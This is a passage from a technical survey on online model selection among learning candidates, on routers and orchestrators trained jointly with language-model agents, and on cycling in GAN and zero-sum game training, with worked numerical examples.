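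However, the developer has to choose η in advance, using the regret bound of the candidate that Corral is supposed to match, and one setting may not suit all candidates. With η = 1/√T, Corral keeps a regret of order √T against suitable fast learners, but its guarantee against a slower algorithm, Epoch-Greedy, is T^(3/4), worse than the T^(2/3) that Epoch-Greedy achieves alone. The regret that Corral adds also grows with N, which *Corralling a Larger Band of Bandits* (2022) attributes to Corral treating the candidates as separate arms and ignoring information they could share.

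### Regret balancing

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, choose among the candidates so that their estimated regrets stay about equal. A candidate whose regret rises quickly gets fewer rounds, but the selector returns to it once the others' regrets have risen to match. Their method needs an upper bound on the best candidate's regret, and they prove that near-optimal regret is impossible without knowing such a bound. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020) gives each candidate its own bound and drops candidates that do worse than their bound allows. Theoretical bounds are often loose, so this test may be slow to detect a poor candidate.

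*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) estimates the bounds during the run. Its algorithm, D³RB, assumes that candidate i's regret after being picked n times is at most d_i·√n, and starts with a low estimate of d_i. In each round it picks the candidate with the smallest estimated d_i·√n, then compares that candidate's average reward with the best average among all candidates. If the gap is larger than the estimate and random noise can explain, it doubles the estimate of d_i. Picking the smallest d_i·√n keeps these values roughly equal across candidates, so two candidates with estimates of 1 and 2 get about 80% and 20% of the rounds.

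Up to constants and logarithms, D³RB's regret is at most

d·N·√T + d²·√(NT),

where d is the highest value that the best candidate's coefficient reaches. This protects steady learners better than late developers. Suppose a candidate loses 0.5 per round for 1,000 rounds and then makes no more mistakes. Alone, its regret is only 500, but its coefficient peaks at 500/√1,000, or about 15.8. With two candidates and a million rounds, the second term alone is about 350,000, so the bound promises very little. D³RB's averages over past rounds also lag behind recent improvement, as in the two-model example.

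### What no selector can achieve

Some of these losses are unavoidable. In *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, Marinov and Zimmert (2021) consider candidates that search nested sets of policies, such as decision trees with up to 5, 10 or 20 levels. A larger set may contain a better policy, but finding it takes more data. They prove that, even when the data come from a fixed distribution, no selector can match on every set at once the best regret possible for an algorithm designed for that set alone. Lower regret on some sets means higher regret on others, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of best possible trade-offs.

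Slow learning curves create a separate problem. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, study arms whose rewards rise with use, but by less each time. No algorithm can guarantee low regret here, so they compare an algorithm's total reward with that of the best arm. With k arms, the best randomised algorithm collects only about 1/√k as much in the worst case, or a tenth with 100 arms. In the hardest cases, most arms level off after T/√k of the T rounds and one keeps improving, so the selector has to spend a long time on an arm to find out whether it will level off.

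Curves that rise faster at the start make the problem easier. If every arm's reward after t rounds is at least (t/T)^β times its final reward, the ratio improves from √k to about k^(β/(1+β)). For 100 arms and β = ½, the ratio falls from 10 to about 4.6. Predictable curves also help, but *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) proves that regret must grow at least as fast as T^(4/5) when each arm's reward rises linearly.

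These results are compatible with Corral's guarantee. A candidate that keeps improving throughout the run can have regret R(T) proportional to T even when it runs alone, and Corral's bound is then uninformative.

### Choosing among networks in training

*Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) used D³RB to choose among three agents with different neural network designs as they learned to play Atari games. In each episode, one agent played and learned. The table shows each agent's share of the episodes.

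| Game | One convolutional layer | Best design | Fewer parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Averaged over three random seeds, D³RB performed as well as the best agent did when trained alone. Its protection against starvation used a lot of training, though. The agent with fewer parameters received between a fifth and a quarter of the training, or slightly more, even though it failed in almost every game. In the paper's theorem, each agent's share is proportional to 1/d_i², but the proof supports this only up to constant factors.

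In a second experiment, the candidates were five agents learning simulated movement tasks with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.000001. A standard bandit algorithm, UCB, led at first but then levelled off because it kept choosing a step size that had worked well early in training, even after another became better. D³RB and a related balancing method did best of the six selectors tested, which also included Corral.

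Selection can also protect against unlucky starting values. If a training run fails 30% of the time, four independent runs all fail only 0.8% of the time, and the selector can concentrate on a successful one. But D³RB's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so adding more runs eventually hurts more than it helps.

Some systems can train a candidate without using its answers. *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2025) treats training and deployment as separate choices. Its selector uses optimistic loss estimates to pick the m candidates that could plausibly turn out best, and trains them. It then deploys the one with the lowest cautious estimate. A recommendation service could do this by scoring several models on each request while showing users only one model's output. When regret grows like √T, training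 four candidates per round instead of one roughly halves the regret. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this selector's regret rate by more than logarithmic factors.

In a test on dosing the drug warfarin, the selector trained two of seven classifiers per round. Its total loss was 6,604, compared with 6,589 for the best single classifier. The method requires feedback, such as a correct label, that can score answers the system did not use. It also requires advance knowledge of how fast each candidate learns.

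Sharing data among candidates is another way to keep them from falling behind. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) reports that sharing speeds up each candidate's learning, as the paper's theory predicts. But in reinforcement learning, the data depend on which agent acted. To let a second agent learn from the first agent's episode, Afshar and Pacchiano describe a correction that weights the episode by how much more likely the second agent was to take the same actions. This weight is a product over all steps, so if each of 100 actions is 10% more likely under the second agent, the weight is almost 14,000. The correction is even less stable for language models, which choose thousands of tokens in a long answer.

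*Actor-Curator* (2026) also uses a bandit method, but to choose which problems a single language model trains on next. As in the experiments above, the value of each option changes as the model learns, though there are no competing models to deprive of training.

### What carries over to neural candidates

The practical lessons carry over more easily than the guarantees. Candidates need enough training for slow improvement to show, and the data they receive should not depend too heavily on when the selector favoured them. Training candidates in the background meets both needs without exposing users to a weak model, provided the system can score answers it does not use.

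Corral's importance weighting is harder to use with neural networks. Under plain gradient descent, dividing a loss by p also divides the update by p. For the squared loss in the section on competing models, a step size of 0.1 is safe, but if p = 0.05, the effective step size is 2 and each update triples the model's distance from its target. Afshar and Pacchiano pass unweighted episodes to their agents, even with Corral as the selector, so their experiments test Corral's selection method outside the conditions of its theorem.

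The regret bounds are also difficult to apply, because developers rarely know how fast a large network will improve. D³RB can estimate regret during training, but only by comparing candidates with one another. If all the candidates are undertrained, it cannot detect that one would eventually do much better.

Most of the theory also assumes that a candidate changes only when it receives feedback, and that the same behaviour always earns the same average reward. The first assumption often fails for experts in a language model, because training one expert also changes layers that the others use. The second fails when a judge learns during training.

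These selectors look for one candidate that is best overall, but a router may need a different candidate for each input. Latypov and colleagues leave per-input selection to future work. A router could run a separate bandit for each kind of input, but each bandit would have less data and would have to repeat the exploration.

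## Routers and orchestrators trained together with language-model agents

Many AI systems choose among complete language models instead of experts inside one network. A router may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model. An *orchestrator* splits a task into parts, assigns them to other models, called sub-agents, and combines their results. Both choose among *agents*, which are language models with their own instructions and sometimes their own tools. Developers have usually trained routers for fixed agents, but in some systems from 2026 they train both the selector and the agents.

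### Collapse with frozen models

A router can end up sending nearly every query to one model even if none of the candidate models learn. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers on benchmarks with prerecorded results and costs for every model, so the candidates could not change. As the budget per query rose, existing routers increasingly chose the strongest and most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would have done equally well. Several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, while an ideal router would have sent it fewer than 20%. The paper's first version, *When Routing Collapses* (February 2026), called this routing collapse.

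For example, suppose that out of 100 queries, a cheap and an expensive model both answer 70 correctly, only the cheap one answers another 5, only the expensive one answers another 10, and neither answers the last 15. The cheap model is then 75% accurate and the expensive one 80%. A router that has learned only these averages sends all 100 queries to the expensive model and gets 80 right. An ideal router sends the expensive model only the 10 queries that the cheap one can't answer but it can, and gets 85 right.

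In the November 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues conclude that close calls between models only partly explain the problem. The routers are also biased toward expensive models whatever the query, and this bias shows when the budget is large enough to afford those models. Their own router, EquiRouter, learns from pairs of models to give the higher rank to the one that does clearly better on a query, or to the cheaper one if both do equally well.

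On RouterBench, a collection of text tasks, EquiRouter matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89.1% of the cost of always using that model. The best earlier router needed 97.5%, and five of the seven earlier routers that predict performance never reached that accuracy at any budget. Without its rule for ties, EquiRouter's cost rose only to 89.3%. Most of the saving came from learning to compare models query by query, which supports the idea that the earlier routers relied too much on a model's general strength.

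Collapse alone is therefore not evidence of co-adaptation. Whether the models were also learning affects how quickly a better router can repair the system. If they were frozen, the router can use the neglected models immediately because they are as good as ever, but if they were learning, the neglected models have missed training that a better router cannot make up for at once.

### Routing by familiarity in CERA-MoA

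*CERA-MoA* (Jiang, He and Fang, 2026) trains a router and several agents in one loop. In the main set-up, four agents share the language model Qwen3-4B, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. The agents' instructions assign no roles, so any specialisation has to come from training. The router sends each training query to one or more agents. Each chosen agent writes eight answers, an automatic checker scores them, and the agent learns from the scores by reinforcement learning. An agent updates its weights only after collecting 16 queries, so agents that the router chooses more often also learn faster.

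The router gives each agent a *familiarity score* for each query. It first passes the query through a frozen language model and records the model's internal activity halfway and three-quarters of the way through its layers. For each agent, two small networks then turn this activity into vectors. One network has random weights that never change, and the other learns. If d is the distance between the two vectors, after scaling each to length 1, the agent's familiarity is

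f = exp(−2d).

The frozen network only provides a fixed target and contains no information about the agent's skill. The learning network moves towards that target when the agent does well and away from it when the agent does badly.

The router goes down its ranking and adds agents until their familiarity scores total at least 0.7. One agent at a distance of 0.17 has a familiarity of 0.71 and is enough by itself. Two agents at a distance of 0.5 have a familiarity of 0.37 each, which together is also enough. If all four agents are at a distance of 1, their scores total only 0.54, so the router uses all of them. If the learning networks start with random weights, all four agents also train on the first queries, before the router has developed any preference, because two random vectors of this size are usually about 1.41 apart, which gives each agent a familiarity of about 0.06.

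During training, the router ranks agents by

s_i = f_i + 2·√(log T/(n_i + 1)) + 2·H_i,

where T is the number of queries so far, n_i is the number that agent i has trained on, and H_i measures how varied its answers have been. The middle term is an exploration bonus of the kind common in bandit algorithms. Suppose that after 10,000 queries, agent A has trained on 5,000 and has a familiarity of 0.75, while agent B has trained on 100 and has a familiarity of 0.3. Leaving out the last term, A's score is 0.84 and B's is 0.90, so B ranks first. The bonus does not count towards the 0.7, so the router adds A as well. Exploration here usually means giving the neglected agent a partner, which also allows a direct comparison.

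### How the router learns from its own choices

After the agents have answered, the router calculates each agent's relative advantage, which is its average reward minus the average for all the chosen agents. If agent 1 earns 0.75 and agent 2 earns 0.25, their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. Agent 1's familiarity score for this kind of query then rises, and agent 2's falls. The push on a weaker agent stops once its distance reaches 1. When Jiang and colleagues removed this limit, all the familiarity scores fluctuated violently and failed to grow.

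An agent that answers alone has no partner to compare with, so the router uses its raw reward as its advantage. Jiang and colleagues chose this rule to make familiarity rise steadily. But a lone agent that earns only 0.25 then gets the same increase in familiarity as an agent that earns 0.75 while its partner earns 0.25. Rewards can be negative only through a penalty for very long answers, so a lone agent's familiarity hardly ever falls. As it rises, the agent answers more queries alone, and the router has fewer chances to detect that another agent would do better.

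The rule therefore strengthens existing assignments, and the bonuses in the ranking are the main thing that counteracts this effect. The rule also prevents the convergence result for users choosing among services from applying here, because the router's updates do not follow the error rate of the whole system, even though the agents and router both gain from correct answers.

### Results and missing controls

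The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B on nine test sets from the same sources as the training data and on six new benchmarks. The strongest baseline, AT-GRPO, trains several agents in a predetermined workflow.

| Method | Nine familiar test sets | Six new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without further training | 49.6 | 53.0 |
| Best router over untrained agents | 53.1 | 57.9 |
| Single-agent training | 59.4 | 70.5 |
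| AT-GRPO | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| CERA-MoA | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| CERA-MoA, always one agent per query | 61.4 | 70.1 |
| CERA-MoA, router predicts rewards directly | 60.8 | 70.1 |
| CERA-MoA, no exploration in training | 57.1 | 63.9 |
| CERA-MoA, always three agents in training | 63.1 | 72.3 |

CERA-MoA had the best average, and it also led with two other base models and with a mixed pool of three. Part of its lead comes from having agents vote on queries that have a definite solution. With only one agent per query, it scored 2.0 points higher than single-agent training on the familiar test sets and 0.4 points lower on the new ones. Even with voting, CERA-MoA generated only 13% more text than the one-agent version, which suggests that it usually calls a single agent.

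When the router predicted each agent's reward directly, the system scored slightly below AT-GRPO, and the predictions oscillated during training. Jiang and colleagues say the predictions oscillated because an agent's reward on the same query keeps changing as it learns. Familiarity scores, by contrast, rose smoothly. Some of that smoothness is built in, since a lone agent's score can barely fall, so it is weak evidence that the router tracks the agents' abilities more accurately. The system's higher test score with familiarity scores is better evidence.

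The agents specialised. One took most of the queries, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its long step-by-step reasoning. Another focused on programming, a third on short problems in mathematics and logic, and the fourth on general reasoning. Without exploration, one agent received the vast majority of queries and two others hardly took part. The system then did worse than single-agent training, possibly because some queries still went to agents with very little training.

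The constant in the familiarity formula also affected exploration indirectly. When Jiang and colleagues lowered it from 2 to 1, the score on the familiar test sets fell to 55.3. With the lower constant, an agent at a distance of 1 has a familiarity of 0.37 instead of 0.14, so two agents are enough to reach 0.7 even on a query that no agent handles well. The router stops adding agents too early, and the agents it leaves out miss training.

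The evidence that specialisation makes the system more accurate is weaker. Training three of the four agents on every query leaves them much less room to specialise, yet this version scored 63.1, almost the same as the default, while needing more than twice as much generated text. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 during training also activates more agents, but the score fell to about 61. Jiang and colleagues attribute that drop to diluted specialisation, which fits poorly with the three-agent result. They list a single random seed, so differences of about two points, including the lead over AT-GRPO, may partly reflect chance.

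Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a freezing test. The routers over untrained agents come closest to one, but those agents differ from CERA-MoA's in their training as well as in being frozen. A direct test would freeze the finished agents and train a new router for them, or freeze the router partway through training and keep training the agents.

### Taking turns in EvolveRouter

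*EvolveRouter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating the router and updating the agents. Its 24 agents combine four language models with six prompt styles, such as step-by-step reasoning and debate. Updating an agent changes its prompt but not the model's weights.

All 24 agents answer every training question, so the router can learn from every agent's result. This avoids the partial feedback that Corral has to correct for. The training target gives each agent a share of the total weight based on its F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. At test time, the router calls agents in order of rank until agents with enough of the total weight agree on an answer. This usually takes 3 to 7 agents.

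After each round of router training, the system chooses which prompts to rewrite. It first looks for prompt styles that do poorly with several models, then ranks the agents by

priority = (1 − F1)·(α + w),

where w is the agent's average weight in the router and α is a small constant. With α = 0.01, an agent with an F1 of 0.3 and a weight of 0.01 has a priority of 0.014. An agent with an F1 of 0.5 and a weight of 0.10 has a priority of 0.055, so the system rewrites its prompt first even though it makes fewer mistakes. The router's choices thus decide which agents improve, as in the allocation loop, although here poor results also attract help.

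In EvolveRouter, a language model proposes several new versions of each prompt, and the system keeps one only if it passes a check on validation questions. The router then continues training from its previous state, and the system undoes that update if results get worse. Only two or three of the 24 agents change per round. EvolveRouter resembles the alternating updates that converge under a common reward, because it changes the prompts and the router in turn and rejects changes that fail its checks. However, the checks use limited samples of questions, so a change that passes can still worsen results on other questions.

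The table gives F1 scores on five question-answering benchmarks, all without the rule for stopping early.

| Version | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | NGQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 75.5 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| After one round | 76.5 | 70.3 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 50.3 | 65.5 |
| After the last round | 76.5 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 53.3 | 67.0 |
| New prompts, router retrained from scratch | 75.8 | 70.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 48.1 | 64.4 |
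| Rewriting only the worst agent | 76.2 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 63.6 |

Rewriting prompts in this way helped on all five benchmarks, most on TriviaQA. Rewriting only the agent with the lowest F1 did not help on average. Huang and colleagues explain that an agent the router already avoids has little effect on the final answer. That explains the lack of improvement, but not the drop of more than 3 points on TriviaQA. Scores with the original prompts had a standard deviation of 3.7 on that benchmark, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

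Retraining the router from scratch removed most of the gain. Huang and colleagues conclude that routing and prompts are tightly coupled, and that the router should keep what it has learned about the unchanged agents. A simpler explanation may be that a router that continues from its previous state has trained for longer in total. When both routers started from scratch, the new prompts added only 0.3 points on average, so much of the improvement may come from the extra training. Continuing to train the original router on the original prompts for the same number of steps would settle the question. The main ablations include a version with fixed prompts but none with a fixed router.

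### Training an orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

An orchestrator makes more choices than a router. It decides how to divide a task, how many sub-agents to use and what instructions to give each one. Zhang distinguishes three ways to train an orchestrator: freeze the sub-agents, train the orchestrator and sub-agents together against a shared standard, or give each level its own training signal. Freezing the sub-agents uses the fewest resources and is the most common approach.

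Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator whose sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator treats their results as observations of the outside world. The team chose this design to avoid instability in joint training and the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out whose actions caused a result. A shared reward based on the final answer gives sub-agents misleading feedback, because some may have done poor work when the answer is correct, and most may have done good work when it is wrong.

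Freezing the sub-agents did not remove the risk of collapse. The orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself, which the team calls *serial collapse*. To prevent this, it added a reward for creating sub-agents. That reward encouraged the opposite fault, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. A further reward for finished subtasks discouraged this. The total was

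reward = λ₁·(sub-agents created) + λ₂·(subtasks finished) + (quality of the result),

and the team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only the result counted. Zhang notes that an orchestrator can fall back into serial collapse as these extra rewards fade.

The team also limited the number of *critical steps*, which includes the orchestrator's own steps but only the slowest sub-agent's steps in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 14 and 36 steps, the stage counts as 37 critical steps. Dividing the same 60 steps evenly would reduce the count to 21. Adding sub-agents therefore lowers the count only if it shortens the longest piece of work.

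On searches that need many separate facts, the trained system reached an F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. This supports using parallel sub-agents, but it doesn't show that freezing them is better than training them, because the team reports no jointly trained version.

### Why joint training can become unstable

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, identify one cause of the instability. They start from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method in which the system attempts the same question several times. If an attempt earns reward R, every output in it receives the advantage

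(R − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over all attempts at that question. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With several agents, the same μ and σ apply to all of them, although some agents may take part mainly in difficult attempts.

Suppose a team attempts a question ten times and succeeds nine times, so μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3. It calls its search agent once in one successful attempt and four times in the failed one. The search agent's output in the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.33, and each of its four outputs in the failed attempt has an advantage of −3. Training therefore pushes strongly against four of the search agent's five outputs, largely because the team called it most often in the attempt that failed.

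Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of agent k's update grows with the factor

[σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²]/σ²,

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation over that agent's own outputs. In the example, μ_k = 0.2 and σ_k = 0.4, so the factor is about 7.2. Their remedy is to use μ_k and σ_k in place of μ and σ, which makes the factor exactly 1. The search agent's advantages then become +2 for the success and −0.5 for each of the four outputs in the failure, and they average zero. The formula also has a term for any link between rewards and the direction of the updates, which Feng and colleagues found to be much smaller in practice.

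They tested this on a team that answers questions by searching for documents. A verifier agent decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

| Model size | Agents' weights | Single agent | Team with shared μ and σ | Team with separate μ and σ |
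|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | shared | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| 3 billion | separate | 32.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| 7 billion | shared | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion | separate | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

In the run that scored 28.0%, the team learned never to call the search agent. The score rose to 42.9% with each agent's own standard deviation and the shared mean, and to 39.1% with each agent's own mean and the shared standard deviation. In the other three rows, separate statistics added between 1 and 2.4 points, so the evidence for a severe failure comes from one configuration.

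The failure may have been a case of co-adaptation. Large, erratic updates could have made the search agent worse. The verifier would then have done better by not calling it, and without calls the search agent could not have recovered. But the verifier's own updates could also have caused the failure. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, for example, was liable to neglect its sub-agents even though they were frozen. Repeating the run with a frozen search agent would distinguish between the two explanations.

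The 7-billion-parameter team did not fail in this way when all three agents shared one set of weights. Sharing may have helped because updates from the other two roles also train the model that does the searching, even when the search role is rarely used. Feng and colleagues offer a related explanation, that agents with separate weights can diverge until one set of statistics no longer suits them all.

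### Separate signals for each level

In Zhang's third regime, the orchestrator and sub-agents all learn, each from its own training signal. A *central critic*, a model with access to the whole team's work that estimates how well it is going, can help divide the credit. Zhang's main example is M-GRPO, which calculates separate advantages for the main agent and the sub-agents below it. MATPO uses one model both to plan and to carry out the plan, with a different advantage for each role. DEPART alternates between training the planner and the executor.

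These methods can improve every part of the team, but they need more engineering, including a separate store of training data for each role. They can also count credit twice. If a useful message and the decision that led to it each earn a reward, training may reinforce that part of the work too strongly. Zhang found no published method that divides the team's reward exactly among such signals.

| Regime | What learns | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
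|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen sub-agents | Orchestrator | Sub-agents do not change while it learns | Sub-agents cannot improve |
| Joint training with a shared baseline | Orchestrator and sub-agents | The whole team can adapt | Updates can become unstable |
| Separate signals | Orchestrator and sub-agents | Each role gets feedback suited to it | Dividing credit correctly |

In all three regimes, an orchestrator that calls a sub-agent does not observe what would have happened without the call. Running both versions of every decision would reveal this, but the computation required grows quickly in tasks with hundreds of steps. Zhang found no method that directly estimates the missing outcome when training an orchestrator to create sub-agents. Developers rely on extra rewards or search rules instead.

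The web-research experiment by Wu and colleagues showed that freezing the sub-agents is not always safer for performance. In that experiment and in the tests by Feng and colleagues, joint training worked best when each agent's feedback reflected its own part in the work.

### Deployed routers and orchestrators

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on signals from real use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were measurably correct. It also said it planned to combine the models into one.

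The three signals offer different protection against a self-reinforcing router. Measured correctness can guard against this if the check is independent of the router and the models. When a user switches models, the router gets a comparison on the same question that it would otherwise lack. Preferences are riskier, because users may favour an answer that is pleasant or confident but wrong. All three signals concern the router, whereas co-adaptation would also require the models to train on the conversations it sends them. OpenAI's launch announcement did not describe such training.

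Public information about deployed orchestrators is also limited. Zhang found that, as of May 2026, the documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explained how these programming tools run agents in parallel, but not whether the companies train that coordination with reinforcement learning. The clearest public example of a trained orchestrator was Moonshot's, which learned to direct up to 100 frozen sub-agents.

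## Generators trained against a learned judge: cycling and its remedies

Training may never settle when the judge gains what the candidate loses, whereas selectors and candidates that share a reward tend to settle, though not always on a good solution. The best-known example of this problem is in *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has a single candidate, the generator, which turns random numbers into images. The judge, usually called the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the judge classifies as real.

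If a share ρ of the real examples and a share π of the generated ones have some feature, the best possible judge gives an example with that feature a probability ρ/(ρ + π) of being real. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to language models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human-written stories. A judge that could see only tone would give an ominous story a 17% chance of being human and any other story a 64% chance, so the generator would write fewer ominous stories. If it overcorrected to 2%, the retrained judge would give ominous stories an 83% chance, and the generator would start writing more of them again. At equilibrium both shares are 10%, every story gets 50%, and neither side can gain by changing, but this equilibrium is difficult to reach.

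### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to two numbers. In its *Dirac-GAN*, every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs the same number x. The judge gives any number z the suspicion score y·z, so its only parameter is the slope y. In the simplest version, the generator updates x to lower f = xy, and the judge updates y to raise it.

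Suppose the generator starts at x = 1 and the judge at y = 0. The judge learns a positive slope, because every positive number it receives is fake, and this slope pushes the generator down towards 0. The slope keeps growing as long as x is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0 and pushes the generator on into negative numbers. The judge then has to reverse its slope before the generator turns back, and the same thing happens on the other side.

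Training does not settle the pair at the equilibrium, x = y = 0. When the generator outputs exactly 0, real and generated data both score 0 whatever the judge's slope. Training therefore does not flatten the slope, and a non-zero slope moves the generator away again. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with infinitely small steps, x² + y² never changes, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever. This holds for a family of loss functions, including the one in the original GAN.

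Some newer judges compare a real and a generated example side by side instead of scoring each alone. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that in the Dirac-GAN this comparison produces the same gradients as separate scoring, so training cycles in the same way.

### Two matrices for f = xy

Actual training takes steps of a finite size h. If both players update at once, then

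x_new = x − h·y and y_new = y + h·x.

With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the pair (x, y) by the matrix

M = [1, −0.1; 0.1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The new squared distance from equilibrium is (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, and 1,000 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The pair completes a turn roughly every 63 steps, so it spirals outward through about 16 turns.

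Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. Taking 10,000 steps of 0.01 covers the same number of turns and multiplies the distance by 1.65. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance grows for every fixed step size when the players update simultaneously. If the players take turns instead, the pair stays on a closed loop.

The rotation comes from the opposite signs of the two off-diagonal entries, −0.1 and 0.1. If both players tried to lower xy, both entries would be −0.1 and the pair would not rotate. The off-diagonal entries always match in this way when the updates follow the slope of a single potential function, but they don't match here because the players' rewards are opposed.

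A small penalty on the judge changes the outcome. Subtracting (γ/2)·y² from the judge's payoff makes its slope decay unless the data keep renewing it, so that y_new = y + h(x − γy). With γ = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the matrix becomes

M = [1, −0.1; 0.1, 0.98].

When a two-by-two matrix rotates the pair, each step multiplies the distance, on average over the long run, by the square root of the matrix's determinant. Here the determinant is 1 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, compared with 1.01 before. After 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰ times its starting value, which is less than 1%.

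The determinant is 1 − hγ + h², so for any γ below 2 the pair converges only if the step h is smaller than the penalty γ. With γ = 0.2, the pair circles endlessly at a step of 0.2 and spirals outward at a step of 0.3. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears, and with small steps the pair approaches equilibrium much as in ordinary minimisation.

### Penalties in full-sized GANs

In a real GAN, the corresponding penalty falls on how steeply the judge's score changes around the real images. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with this penalty, training converges at an exponential rate under several conditions:

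- Training starts close enough to equilibrium, and the steps are small enough.
- The generator is able to reproduce the real data exactly, and at equilibrium the judge's score is zero on and around those data.
- The judge is powerful enough to detect any departure from the real data.
- The loss function and the sets of equivalent equilibria satisfy some smoothness conditions.

The theorem is local, so it guarantees nothing about a generator that starts far from the data. In the paper's experiments, GANs trained without the penalty soon produced only a narrow range of images. With the penalty, a single model trained stably on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

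Adding random noise to both real and generated data has a similar effect in the Dirac-GAN, but only if the loss function is curved, as the original GAN loss is. With f = xy, which is not curved, noise leaves the circling unchanged. Earlier theory had also shown that unpenalised GANs can converge locally when the real data fill their space instead of lying on a thin surface within it. Images probably lie on such a surface, because most random arrangements of pixels don't form a recognisable picture.

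### Convergence theorems for zero-sum games

The circling also occurs outside GANs. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who favour whatever would have done best against their opponent's past play, with a *regulariser* that keeps them from jumping to extremes. In a zero-sum game, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called *Poincaré recurrence*. This holds even if the players use different regularisers, and it extends to networks of players in pairwise zero-sum games.

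The theorem applies to continuous time and requires an interior equilibrium, where each player uses every option with positive probability. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains the result by analogy with physics. The total distance from equilibrium behaves like conserved energy, so paths cannot escape. The dynamics also preserve volume, so nearby starting points cannot all shrink towards a single point. Poincaré proved that these two properties force almost every path to return near its starting point.

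*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) studies a standard learning rule that multiplies the weight of each option according to its payoff. It proves that in discrete time, if the equilibrium is interior, play moves away from it and towards the boundary, where players almost never choose some of their options. Gradually reducing the step size does not prevent this.

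These results are compatible with the older theorem that average strategies converge, because the averages can approach equilibrium while the latest strategies get no closer to it. If the payoff is linear in each player's strategy and the players' regrets after T rounds are R₁ and R₂, neither player could gain more than (R₁ + R₂)/T by deviating from the average strategies. With regrets of 1,000 each after a million rounds, neither could gain more than 0.002.

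The condition on regret is necessary. In the game f = xy with steps of 0.1, if the players take turns updating, the average of their first 1,000 positions is at most about 2% as far from equilibrium as the starting point. If they update simultaneously, their positions grow so large that the average is about 1.4 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point.

Average strategies are also hard to use with neural networks. A generator that outputs −1 half the time and 1 the other half averages 0 but never produces 0, and a nonlinear judge would distinguish each output from 0. Averaging the weights of two networks generally does not average their behaviour. A developer who wants the average strategy has to keep many saved versions and pick one at random for each use.

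The *optimistic* and *extragradient* methods make the latest strategies converge by anticipating the opponent's movement. The optimistic method replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. For f = xy with step size h = 0.1, the extragradient update matrix is [0.99, −0.1; 0.1, 0.99], which has determinant 0.9901.

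| Method, with steps of 0.1 | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 145 |
| Penalty of 0.2 on the judge | 0.006 |
| Extragradient | 0.007 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.006 |

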